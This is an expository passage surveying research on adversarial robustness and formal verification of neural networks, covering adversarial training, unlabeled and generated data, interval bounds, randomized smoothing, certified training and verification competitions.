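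Keeping γ small limits the worst loss even without penalizing the predicted rise, because the loss can never be negative. Suppose training reduces γ to 0.05 on this picture, where the original loss is 0.2. If some change had a predicted rise of more than 0.25, the opposite change would take the loss below zero. The worst loss is therefore at most 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.5. At that loss the network still gives the true class a probability of 61%, so its answer is right for every permitted change. In practice this doesn't prove robustness, because a search can underestimate γ. Qin and colleagues derived a related bound for the usual losses. In their experiments, penalizing γ alone worked, but also penalizing the predicted rise worked better on some datasets, especially ImageNet.

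Measuring γ also takes a search, but a much shorter one is enough. With two steps and the penalty on γ alone, a CIFAR-10 network kept 44.5% accuracy under the strongest attack. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, the search took two steps, while adversarial training used thirty. On 128 Google TPU cores, training took 7 hours instead of 36, and accuracy under attack was 47.0% instead of 39.7%.

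The ImageNet figures come from only 1,000 test images, and the researchers left out MultiTargeted, the group's strongest attack, because running it against a thousand classes could take days on 50 graphics cards. The omission probably did not favor the new method, because on CIFAR-10, switching to MultiTargeted lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained network by 5.5 percentage points and that of the new method's locally linear network by only 2.1. The locally linear network's final score of 52.8% was about level with that of the best published network, which used TRADES.

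Local linearization was less necessary than it first seemed. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained a network against two-step attacks and kept the version that did best on separate validation images. It scored 47.8%, only three points below a network trained against ten-step attacks. The group's later record-setting networks all used TRADES with ten-step attacks. Other researchers used the idea for a different purpose. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses the same prediction error as a penalty to prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against attacks that need little computation suddenly loses its robustness to stronger ones.

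### Why stability needs no labels

The second weakness, poor robustness on new images, suggested a need for more data, and labeled images are expensive. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato and colleagues divided the error under attack into two parts. A network fails on an image either because it was wrong to begin with or because a permitted change alters its answer. This gives

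error under attack ≤ error on original images + share of images on which some permitted change alters the answer

Madry's network misclassified 13% of the unaltered test images and about 54% under attack, so around 41 percentage points of its error under attack came from answers that changed. Only the 13% requires true labels to measure, because checking whether a network gives an image the same label before and after a small change can be done on unlabeled images.

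The researchers tried two ways of using unlabeled images. The first penalizes the largest difference between the network's probabilities for the original image and for a changed version. The second trains an ordinary classifier on the labeled images, uses its predictions to label the rest, and then trains a new network adversarially on all the images. Combining the two worked best.

With 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images, the best existing method scored 32.5% under a 20-step attack. Adding 32,000 unlabeled images raised this to 54.1%, and adding them with their true labels would have raised it to 55.5%. On SVHN, with 1,000 labels and changes of up to 0.01, the three figures were 66.0%, 84.4% and 86.2%. The paper reports that unlabeled images gave over 95% of the improvement from labeled ones, but its figures imply about 94% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on SVHN.

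Wrong labels did surprisingly little harm. When the researchers replaced half of the guessed labels with random wrong ones, accuracy under attack fell by less than ten percentage points and remained eight points above the best result without unlabeled images. The network can still learn from a mislabeled image that its answer should not change when the pixel values change slightly.

In 2018, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proposed a simple model that shows why robustness can require more examples than ordinary accuracy. Suppose each input consists of 10,000 numbers. Each number is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner uses the numbers from a single example of the first class as the weights in a weighted sum. For new inputs from that class, the sum averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so its sign gives the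 right class about 99.99% of the time.

An attacker who can change every number by up to 0.5 can lower the sum by 0.5 times the total size of the weights. Noise makes the average size of a weight about 4, so the attacker can lower the sum by about 20,000 and nearly always succeeds. If the learner instead reverses the signs of the examples from the second class and averages 100 examples, the noise in each weight shrinks to a tenth and the average size falls to about 1. The attacker can then lower the sum by only about 5,000, which leaves it well above zero.

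A person needs to label only one of the 100 examples, because a classifier that is right 99.99% of the time can label the others. Uesato and colleagues proved more generally that, in Schmidt's model, one labeled example and enough unlabeled ones give a robust classifier, and that the total number of examples required is the same, up to a constant factor, as when every example is labeled.

### Half a million pictures from the web

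For a realistic test, the researchers used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that others had built by searching the web for 75,062 words. CIFAR-10 is a small, hand-checked part of it. They used an ordinary classifier to pick the images that looked most like CIFAR-10's ten classes, and removed near-copies of the test images. With 200,000 extra images and a 106-layer network, they reached 56.3% accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack.

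Much of this gain may have come from the network's depth. At 34 layers, the same depth as the published TRADES network, the extra images added five points under a 20-step attack but only 0.8 under MultiTargeted. Using 500,000 images made the result worse, probably because many of the additional images did not belong to any of the ten classes.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues independently had the same idea and published it in the same month, in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They too labeled the images with an ordinary classifier. To choose 500,000 of them, they trained a classifier with an eleventh class, "none of these". Their loss measured correctness on the original image and stability under attack, whereas Uesato's combined method also measured correctness under attack.

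Under one attack that both papers used, the best networks were about one percentage point apart in accuracy, and Carmon and colleagues concluded that they could not tell which loss was better. AutoAttack, a stronger attack, later showed a larger gap, with 59.5% accuracy for Carmon's network and 56.0% for Uesato's, even though Carmon's had fewer layers (28). The papers differed in too many other ways for this gap to settle which loss was better.

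Carmon's group also measured how much the labels contributed, using SVHN, which comes with 531,000 extra labeled images. At 4/255, a network trained without the extra images scored 75.3% under attack. Adding them without their labels raised this to 86.0%, and adding the labels as well raised it to 86.4%, so nearly all the benefit came from the images. Relevance mattered more than labels. Images chosen at random from the web collection gave almost no benefit, but a set in which half the images were relevant still helped.

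### Testing the ingredients one by one

By 2020 researchers had proposed many refinements to adversarial training, usually testing several at once. Gowal and colleagues measured the effects of such refinements separately in a 2020 study. Their baseline was a network with 28 layers and 36 million parameters. The table shows accuracy under a combination of two attacks, AutoAttack and MultiTargeted.

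| Change to the baseline | CIFAR-10 alone | With 500,000 unlabeled images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 58.4% |
| TRADES loss | 51.9% | 59.5% |
| Swish instead of ReLU | 51.4% | 59.5% |
| Weight averaging | 52.1% | 59.1% |
| 46 layers, each twice as wide | 53.2% | 61.1% |
| All of these, with 70 layers and 267 million parameters | 57.1% | 65.9% |

Swish is an activation function that resembles a ReLU with its corner rounded off. An earlier study had suggested that smooth functions help in general, but several others in this experiment did worse than ReLU. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses it for the final network:

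average ← τ × average + (1 − τ) × current weights

With τ = 0.995, the average mostly reflects the last 200 or so updates.

Extra unlabeled images gave the largest gain, 7.6 points for the baseline, and larger networks gave the second largest. For the same training time, a deeper network did better than a wider one. Selecting 500,000 extra images with a different classifier added 0.7 points, while enlarging the set to a million slightly lowered the score. Giving the unlabeled images 70% of each training batch instead of 50% added about one point.

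Some of these differences are too small to mean much. Ten runs of the baseline varied by about a quarter of a point, and the group trained each of the other versions only twice and kept the better one. The combined result is much clearer, beating the previous best by 3.5 points without extra data and by 6.4 with it. Even a network no larger than the previous best beat it by more than three points in each case.

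The study also found a new example of misleading evaluation. A large network trained with MART, a published variant of TRADES, scored an apparent record of 71.1% under a 20-step attack but only 60.6% under the stronger combination.

### Overfitting and the use of averages

During adversarial training, accuracy under attack eventually begins to fall on the test images while it continues to rise on the training images, often soon after the training procedure switches to smaller updates. In ordinary training, accuracy on test images usually keeps improving or levels off. Leslie Rice and colleagues had named this decline robust overfitting, and their remedy was to stop training early. In Gowal's study, training for 400 passes through the data instead of 200 lowered accuracy from 50.8% to 50.2%.

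The standard remedy for overfitting is data augmentation, which alters the training images so that the network never sees the same one twice. Cropping and mirroring were already routine, but three earlier studies, including Gowal's, had found that stronger augmentation did not help adversarial training. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) showed that it does help when combined with weight averaging.

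Their explanation compares weight averaging to a majority vote among earlier versions of the network, though averaging is not literally a vote. Suppose three versions each classify two of three images correctly, and each fails on a different one. A majority vote gets all three right. Voting doesn't help if the versions make the same mistakes, and the result gets worse if later versions are weaker than earlier ones, as happens with robust overfitting. Augmentation can keep successive versions equally good but different, which makes averaging more useful. The researchers found that the versions did have similar total accuracy while differing on individual images.

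The researchers compared three kinds of augmentation: Cutout, which blanks out a patch of the image; CutMix, which replaces a patch with part of another image; and MixUp, which blends two whole images. MixUp prevented overfitting but produced weaker networks throughout training, and with averaging it gained only 0.9 points over ordinary cropping. Cutout did not prevent overfitting, and averaging helped it less. CutMix prevented overfitting without weakening the network. It gained 3.1 points with averaging, but without averaging its best score was about the same as that of ordinary cropping, which would explain why earlier studies had dismissed it. A larger network trained with CutMix reached 60.1% without any extra images.

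### Images from a generator

The CutMix result was still almost six points below that of the best network trained with extra web images. The creators of that image collection had also withdrawn it over offensive content. In March 2021, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues replaced the web images with artificial ones in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* and reached 63.6%, or 64.2% when they also used CutMix. They later split this work into the paper on augmentation and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, in which Gowal and colleagues raised the result to 66.1%, slightly above the 2020 record with real extra images.

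The method has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and a generative model on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The best generator was a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a picture through many small corrections.
2. Generate a large number of new images, and let the ordinary classifier label them.
3. Train the robust network adversarially on a mixture of real and generated images.

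It is surprising that generated images help, since the generator was trained only on the original images. They wouldn't help in Schmidt's model, because a generator fitted to one noisy example would produce inputs centered on that example, and averaging them would give back the same noisy weights. For a generator to help, the original data must contain information that adversarial training alone doesn't use.

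Robust overfitting suggests that a large network can become stable around each of its 50,000 training images without becoming stable between them. The generator supplies images in those gaps, and the network can be trained to be stable around them too. An ordinary classifier trained on the same 50,000 images can label the generated images reasonably well because it already classifies most new images correctly. CutMix and similar methods fill the gaps less well because their images stay close to the ones they alter.

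The group tested the idea with a deliberately poor generator. For each class, it calculated the average training image and how the pixels varied together, then drew 100,000 random images with the same statistics. These images were extremely blurry, but when they made up a fifth of each training batch, accuracy under attack rose by 0.9 points, about the same gain as switching to TRADES. Accuracy fell when they made up more than half.

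Gowal and colleagues stated conditions under which a network with unlimited capacity could do as well when trained on generated images as on real ones. The ordinary classifier must be right on all realistic images. The generator must have some chance of producing every realistic image and must never produce one that is adversarial for that classifier. Real systems meet none of these conditions exactly. For a network with limited capacity, the generated images must also occur with roughly the right frequencies, which explains why images from a good diffusion model helped nearly ten times as much as the blurry ones.

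Despite the gains on CIFAR-10, the problem was still far from solved on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and only 500 training images for each. The method reached 33.5% there. The best network from the 2020 study, trained with extra web images, had reached 36.9%.

### Changes that occur outside the laboratory

The group also applied adversarial training to changes that look more like those in real photographs. In *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (2019), Gowal and others used an image generator that represents different features of a face partly separately. The method keeps the features relevant to the label, such as those that make up a smile, and takes the others from different faces. Training then uses the altered faces that the classifier handles worst, as with the smile classifier Qin described in her talk. This reduced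 a smile detector's error rate by 21%.

*Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021), by Dan Calian and others at DeepMind, deals with blur, noise and fog. It starts with a network that reproduces an image almost exactly. Small adjustments to that network's weights distort the image in complicated ways, and the method searches for the adjustments that most increase the classifier's loss. Classifiers trained on the distorted images did better on standard collections of corrupted images.

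Both methods use the same inner search as Madry's but replace the pixel limit with a limit on what a generator or an image-processing network can produce. The results are harder to interpret because the test doesn't cover distortions that the generator can't produce. This kind of robustness also doesn't necessarily carry over to small pixel changes. Gowal and colleagues noted in 2021 that several earlier methods for realistic variation gave no protection against such changes.

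### The record since 2017

The table gives the main CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. The figures come from AutoAttack, MultiTargeted or both, and the two attacks usually agree to within a few tenths of a point.

| Network | Additional images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Madry's laboratory, 2017 | None | 44.0% |
| TRADES, 2019 | None | about 53% |
| Qin and colleagues, 2019 | None | 52.8% |
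| Uesato and colleagues, 2019 | Web | 56.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | Web | 59.5% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | None | 57.2% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | Web | 65.9% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | None | 60.1% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | Generated | 66.1% |
| Best on the RobustBench leaderboard, April 2026 | Generated | 73.7% |

The record rose by 22 points between 2017 and 2021 and by less than 8 after that. Very little of the rise since 2019 came from a new kind of defense. Researchers still train networks against projected gradient descent or a similar attack, but they use larger networks, many more images and weight averaging.

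The leading network in 2026 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024). Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas that predict robustness from the size of the network, the number of training images and the quality of the generated ones. They found that earlier record holders had used computation inefficiently, and they set the new record by balancing these factors better. The formulas also predict that accuracy under attack will rise slowly and level off at around 90%, so going far beyond the present record by scaling alone would take an impractical amount of computation.

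The best network classifies about 94% of unaltered images correctly, but an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 8/255 can still fool it on about a fifth of all images. Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered images by a few points, since an ordinary network can exceed 97%.

Bartoldson and colleagues showed human volunteers attacked images that had fooled the network, and estimated from their answers that people would also score about 90%, some 16 points above the network. People missed some of the images because the attack had changed them so much that the original label no longer fitted. The assumption that a small change never alters the correct label therefore fails for a few images at 8/255, and a perfect score would be undesirable because it would require labels that no longer fit. The study was small, and its images were designed to fool a network, not to confuse people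 as much as possible, so the human figure is not a worst case as the network's is.

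## How far did guarantees scale?

Guarantees can scale to larger networks, larger inputs, larger changes to those inputs or more complex requirements. The group made progress on all four, but seldom on more than one at a time, and faced a different obstacle in each.

### Four limits

The largest network the group proved anything useful about was the ImageNet classifier trained with interval bound propagation (IBP), which had 8 million parameters according to Gowal and colleagues. The bounds were still quick to compute at this size, but the obstacle was lost accuracy. Among networks not trained for verification, the largest had 2 million parameters, and the obstacles were loose bounds and running time.

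The effect of input size is harder to judge. The ImageNet pictures were scaled down to 64 × 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers each, which is four times as many as in a CIFAR-10 image but far fewer than the 150,528 in a full-size ImageNet picture. The experiment also raised the number of classes from ten to a thousand, so nobody can tell from it how much the extra pixels worsened the result.

For changes to pixels, the limit depended heavily on the dataset. The group proved about 85% of MNIST digits safe when every pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10 it proved about a third of images safe at 8/255, or 0.03, and on ImageNet 6% at 1/255, or 0.004. MNIST is unusually easy because nearly all its pixels are close to black or white, so rounding each one to 0 or 1 undoes changes smaller than 0.5. In general, allowing larger changes loosens the bounds because more ReLUs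 could be either on or off, and training a network to keep the bounds tight makes it less accurate.

The most complex requirements were studied on the smallest networks. The pendulum model that had to respect conservation of energy had 120 parameters. The proofs about random classifiers covered a network with 512 hidden units, and their running time tripled with every additional label. The exact solver ran out of time when checking the output length of a model that read at most three digits.

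The next table sets the three kinds of accuracy side by side. A dash marks a network without a useful proof.

| Images and ε | Network | Unaltered images | Under attack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarial training | 99.3% | 96.3% | – |
| | IBP | 98.3% | 93.9% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial training, semidefinite proof | 80.3% | 64.0% | 32.8% |
| | IBP | 70.2% | 54.9% | 50.0% |
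| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training, Madry's laboratory | 87% | 44.0% | – |
| | IBP | 49.5% | 34.8% | 32.0% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | Adversarial training | 48.5% | 30.0% | – |
| | IBP | 16.0% | 9.1% | 6.1% |

For the IBP networks, the proved share is within five points of the share that survived attack, so a better verifier could have added at most five points. The main loss was in accuracy on unaltered images. The semidefinite row shows good accuracy but loose bounds. Adversarial training kept improving, and the 2026 record of 73.7% under attack at 8/255 is more than twice the share that IBP or CROWN-IBP could prove.

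### What interval bounds can and cannot express

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that the lost accuracy is avoidable in principle. For any continuous function f on a bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds, for every box of inputs in the region, lie within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box. So for any accurate and robust network that intervals can't verify, there is another network that behaves almost identically and that intervals can verify.

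What matters is how the network computes the function. Consider one that equals 1 when x is below 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Two ways to build it are

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)  and  ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For x between 0 and 2, the true outputs of both networks range from 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the first network's output between −1 and 2 because it treats the two ReLUs as unrelated. For the second network, it gives the exact range of 0 to 1.

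The proof cuts f into thin horizontal slices and approximates each with a network made of small bumps, clipping each slice's output to that slice's range. For any box, at most four slices can make the result imprecise, two at the top and two at the bottom. The bumps sit on a grid that becomes impractically large in high dimensions. With only three positions per input value, the grid for a CIFAR-10 image has about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ points. Baader and colleagues said they were settling only whether such networks exist, and left their size and the difficulty of finding them to later work.

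Two years later, the same three researchers proved a result that seems to contradict their earlier one. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers three points on a line, with −2 and 2 in one class and 0 in the other. A network is completely provable for these points if intervals can prove the right label around each one for every radius below 1, which is half the distance to the nearest neighbor. No ReLU network of any shape is completely provable for them.

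The function 1 − |x|, positive for the middle class and negative for the other, shows the difficulty with interval bounds. A network can compute it as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Within a radius r of x = 0, the function's true minimum is 1 − r, so the classification is correct for every r below 1. Interval bounds are calculated as if both ReLUs could equal r at once, which is impossible for any single x. This gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r, which can't prove the classification correct once r reaches 0.5.

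A better-designed network can increase how much robustness interval bounds can prove, but no network lets them prove complete robustness. A completely robust network is positive just inside −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so it must output zero at both. Mirman and colleagues proved that whenever a ReLU network gives two inputs the same output, the interval bounds for some box strictly between them include that output. Intervals therefore cannot rule out zero on some box strictly between −1 and 1.

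The two theorems are compatible because they choose the radius and the network in different orders. For any radius fixed in advance, even 0.99, the 2019 result gives a network that can be verified with intervals at that radius. Mirman and colleagues showed that no single network works for all radii up to 1. They presented their theorem as an explanation of the gap between provable and ordinary accuracy, which seems too strong. The impossibility appears only when the regions around differently labeled points can come arbitrarily close to touching, while experiments on images fix one small ε.

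Mirman and colleagues' second theorem does hold at a fixed radius, though only for networks with one hidden layer. If points at 2, 4, 6 and so on have alternating labels, no such network can be provably robust at radius α on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 of them, which is nine points at a radius of 0.5 and 25 at a radius of 0.1. If robustness doesn't have to be proved with intervals, one hidden layer is enough for any number of these points at every radius below 1. Earlier work cited in the paper had shown that a second hidden layer is enough to restore universal approximation with interval bounds, but also that converting an arbitrary network into a form that intervals can analyze is NP-hard. The difficulty of conversion is probably the more relevant obstacle in practice, since it concerns finding a good network, not whether one exists.

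### Why tighter bounds can train worse

Training with a tighter bound than intervals can give worse results, even if intervals themselves make it hard to find accurate networks. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues measured this effect in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021). They first ranked five bounds by tightness, applying each to the same ordinarily trained MNIST network and adding up the share of images it could verify as ε grew. Then they trained the same network design with each bound and recorded the verified accuracy at ε = 0.3.

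| Bound used in training | Tightness | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox, which keeps exact formulas for units that are always on or off | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP bound, without the return to intervals | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ, equivalent to Wong and Kolter's bound | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The loosest bound gave the best results and the two tightest gave the worst. With a perfect training procedure, hBox at least would have matched or beaten intervals, because it is never looser on any network and can therefore verify any weights that intervals can. Training must therefore be failing to find weights that good.

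Jovanović and colleagues blamed two properties of the bounds, the first of which is discontinuity. For an undecided ReLU, CROWN bounds the output from below with a straight line. This is either the flat line at zero or the sloped line equal to the input, depending on which end of the input's range is further from zero. If the input runs from −1 to 1, CROWN uses the flat line, and the unit contributes at least 0 to the margin. If a small weight update moves the upper end to 1.001, CROWN switches to the sloped line, and the guaranteed contribution drops to −1. The gradient before the update doesn't reflect this drop, because the flat line doesn't depend on the weights. The hBox and CROWN-IBP bounds are also discontinuous.

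The other property is sensitivity. DeepZ has no jumps, but it gives each undecided unit a line with slope u/(u − l), where l and u are the lower and upper ends of the input's range. These ends depend on the weights and on the slopes in earlier layers, so in a deep network the loss curves sharply as the weights change, and a gradient is reliable only for tiny steps. An interval's lower limit after a ReLU is ReLU(l), which has neither jumps nor this sensitivity.

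When the researchers modified the bounds to repair one property, they often damaged another, which made it hard to isolate the effect of any single property. The account therefore remains a well-supported hypothesis. It fits the success of CROWN-IBP's usual schedule, which starts with the tight bound and finishes on intervals. The paradox has an exception on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where CROWN-IBP kept the tight bound to the end and still beat IBP. Mao, Müller and colleagues later wrote in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that a theory of why intervals train so well was still missing.

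### Noise and a vote

A rival method avoids the problem by never looking inside the network. In randomized smoothing, a computer makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how large a change this vote can withstand. They measured a change by its length: square the change in every pixel value, add the squares and take the root. If the winning class gets a share p of the votes and the runner-up a share q, the answer is the same for every change shorter than

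R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The two-class case shows where this comes from. Changing the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The proof uses only the fact that the network assigns 90% of the original cloud to the winning class, and finds the network with that property that would lose the most votes when the cloud moves. This worst-case network separates the classes with a flat boundary at right angles to the movement, with the other 10% of the cloud directly ahead. Its winning share falls to Φ(1.28 − length/σ), where length is the distance the cloud moves, and reaches one half when the length is 1.28σ. No real network with the same 90% share can do worse. The bound is also the best possible from that share alone, because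 the worst-case network changes its answer just beyond the radius.

The argument doesn't depend on layers, activation functions or size, so the method works for networks of any size. Its weakness is that nobody can compute p exactly, so a tester has to estimate it from a sample. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, p is above 93.3% with 99.9% confidence, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.75. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius rises only to about 1.9. Because p is only estimated, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and every certified answer takes thousands of runs of the network. The certificate also applies only to the vote and does not cover a single run.

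Cohen and colleagues reported these results for full-size ImageNet pictures, choosing the best σ for each radius:

| Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

A radius of 1.0 allows one pixel value to change from black to white, or a thousand values to change by 8 steps out of 255 each. The DeepMind group's usual perturbation set lets every value change at once, and its longest change is ε times the square root of the number of values, or about 388ε for a full-size picture. At ε = 1/255 that is 1.52, which is within the radius of 2.0. Smoothing therefore certified at least 19% of the pictures against the same kind of change, while IBP had certified 6% on much smaller pictures. The smoothed classifier was right on 57% of unaltered pictures, compared with 16% for the IBP classifier.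 At ε = 8/255 the longest change is 12.2, far larger than any radius in the table.

Cohen and colleagues credit the first certifiably robust ImageNet classifier to Mathias Lécuyer's group, which had proposed smoothing as a provable defense. Gowal and colleagues had claimed the same first for their IBP network. The claims can both be true if the IBP claim is limited to proofs with no chance of error.

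The DeepMind group soon joined this line of work. Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020), including J. Zico Kolter from the earlier paper, extended smoothing to any kind of noise in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*. An f-divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are by averaging a convex function of the ratio between them, and different functions give different measures. The framework calculates how far the noise distribution moves when the input changes, then how many votes the winning class could lose to a move of that size.

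The simplest case uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any single event. If the winning class has 90% of the votes and an input change moves the noise by a total variation of 0.3, the class keeps at least 60% of the votes and the answer does not change. For bell-curve noise, this argument certifies a radius of 1.05σ, compared with 1.28σ from Cohen's formula, so the choice of divergence affects how much the framework can prove. But the framework also covers types of noise and input changes for which no special formula exists. The group applied it to image classifiers and an audio classifier, and improved on earlier methods in either running time or certified robustness. Hayes, a member of the group, later studied how the choice of divergence changes the guarantee and how the choice of noise determines which kinds of attack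 it covers, in *Extensions and Limitations of Randomized Smoothing for Robustness Guarantees* (2020).

### Training on bounds that may be wrong

Smoothing doesn't suit uses that need certainty or an answer from a single run. For those uses, researchers kept improving verified training, mostly by dropping the requirement that the number used in training be a valid bound. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* separates older sound methods, such as IBP, from newer unsound ones, which aim to estimate the worst loss accurately even if the estimate is sometimes too low. The guarantee is still valid because it comes from a separate verifier, run after training, when there is time to compute a tighter bound.

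The best known is SABR, by Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*. It runs an attack to find a bad input, then pushes a small box around that input through the network instead of the box around the whole perturbation set. In the two-unit network used earlier to explain IBP, the margin is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1, the input is (0.5, 0.2) and ε is 0.1. The true worst margin is 0.1, at x₂ = 0.1, but intervals over the full set give −0.1. A box of radius 0.02 centered at (0.5, 0.12) gives 0.06, which is much closer to the true value. Training then puts less pressure on the network to give up cancellation, so the network keeps more of its accuracy. If the attack misses the worst region, the estimate can be too optimistic, and the verifier will later fail on that image.

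De Palma and colleagues reached the middle ground more directly, with what they call expressive losses. One version is a weighted average:

(1 − α) × (loss under attack) + α × (loss from interval bounds)

With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is IBP. Values in between let a designer choose how much accuracy to trade for provability.

By 2021, the best proved accuracy cited by Mirman and colleagues for CIFAR-10 was 60.5% for changes of 2/255, up from 54% with CROWN-IBP. Ordinary networks were above 95%. It is uncertain how much of the progress since then came from new ideas. In *CTBench*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) retrained the published methods under equal conditions with carefully chosen settings. Almost all of the methods beat their published results, by margins as large as the reported improvements of new methods over old ones. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms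 in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) adds that most papers report a single setting for each method, so a method can look better only because its designers chose a different trade-off between clean and verified accuracy. DeepMind's original comparisons call for the same caution, since Zhang and colleagues found that an unpublished extra term in the loss made a difference of about five points.

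### Verifiers and transformers

Tools for proving properties of trained networks also improved. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The winner was α,β-CROWN, whose Greek letters stand for two improvements to CROWN.

CROWN considers only two slopes for the lower line, 0 and 1, and the α part makes the slope adjustable. This works because any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 never rises above a ReLU. Take a margin of ReLU(z) − z/2 + 0.1, with z between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is 0.1. With a slope of 0 or 1, the lower bound is −0.4. With a slope of 0.5, the terms in z cancel and the bound is exact. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, which runs well on graphics processors. The β part handles branch and bound. When the search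 fixes a unit as on or off, the verifier adds that condition to the bound with a multiplier, much as in DeepMind's 2018 dual method. For harder problems, the tool adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that hold for every real input but rule out some of the impossible combinations the relaxation allows.

The competition shows how gains in one of the four kinds of scale still come with losses in others. The table lists some of the problems that entrants faced, whether or not they solved them.

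| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | Label stays the same when between one and all of the pixel values change |
| Image generator for driving scenes | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | The vehicle in the picture is at the requested distance, as judged by a second network |
| Components of databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | Errors stay within limits, and larger inputs give larger outputs |
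| Power-grid planner | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | Voltages, flows and generation stay close to physical limits |
| Vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Label stays the same at ε = 1/255 |
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | The controller is stable within a given region |

Parameter counts alone are a poor guide to how far guarantees scaled. The largest image generator has 68 million parameters, but only five numbers can vary, so a verifier can divide their ranges into small pieces. The drone controller resembles DeepMind's 2019 pendulum experiment because its proof of stability rests on a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must keep falling. The drone's network is still tiny, but its proof requires much more because it concerns behavior over time, while the pendulum proof covered a single step.

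Transformers, the design behind current language models, are especially hard to verify. Their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, then pass the results through a softmax, and each operation needs its own relaxation. The two vision transformers in the competition have two and three layers, with three attention heads each, and classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow and replaced the usual normalization step with one that is easier to verify. They also removed every image on which an attack with 1,000 restarts had succeeded and every image that a basic verifier could settle. This left 100 images for each network, with a limit of 100 seconds per image. Scores on this set therefore rank the tools but don't give the networks' verified accuracy.

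In 2020, Welbl and colleagues hoped to move on to BERT. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, about 1,400 times as many parameters as the larger of these vision transformers, and the language models now in use are far bigger. The competition's one text problem used a sentence classifier with about 4,000 parameters. The classifier receives 30 numbers instead of words, so the proof doesn't cover the step that converts the sentence into numbers. None of the 25 problem sets included a network that generates text.

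The VNN-COMP organizers would like to go further. At a session in January 2026, they gave vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and spoken or written instructions, as an example of systems that need verification. NNV, a tool entered in 2025, already had a method that scales better to large networks and inputs. The method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that calculates its bounds from sampled runs. As with randomized smoothing, the guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

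## What can go wrong when a guarantee holds?

Even a proof with no chance of error covers only the claim it proves. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, state the usual robustness claim about an image x₀ as

for every x in S(x₀): [score of class t₀ at x] − [highest other score at x] > 0

Here S(x₀) is the perturbation set and t₀ is the class the network assigns to x₀. The claim concerns one network, one image, one perturbation set and one property, so a retrained network or a new image needs a new proof.

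Because t₀ is the network's own answer, the certificate shows that the answer is stable, but not that it is right. Measuring verified accuracy also requires the true label, which testers have for test images but nobody has for a new picture in use. A verifier can still run on the new picture, but it may certify a wrong answer. A verified accuracy of 92% predicts results on new pictures only if they come from the same source as the test set, and Dvijotham and colleagues had criticized that assumption in ordinary testing.

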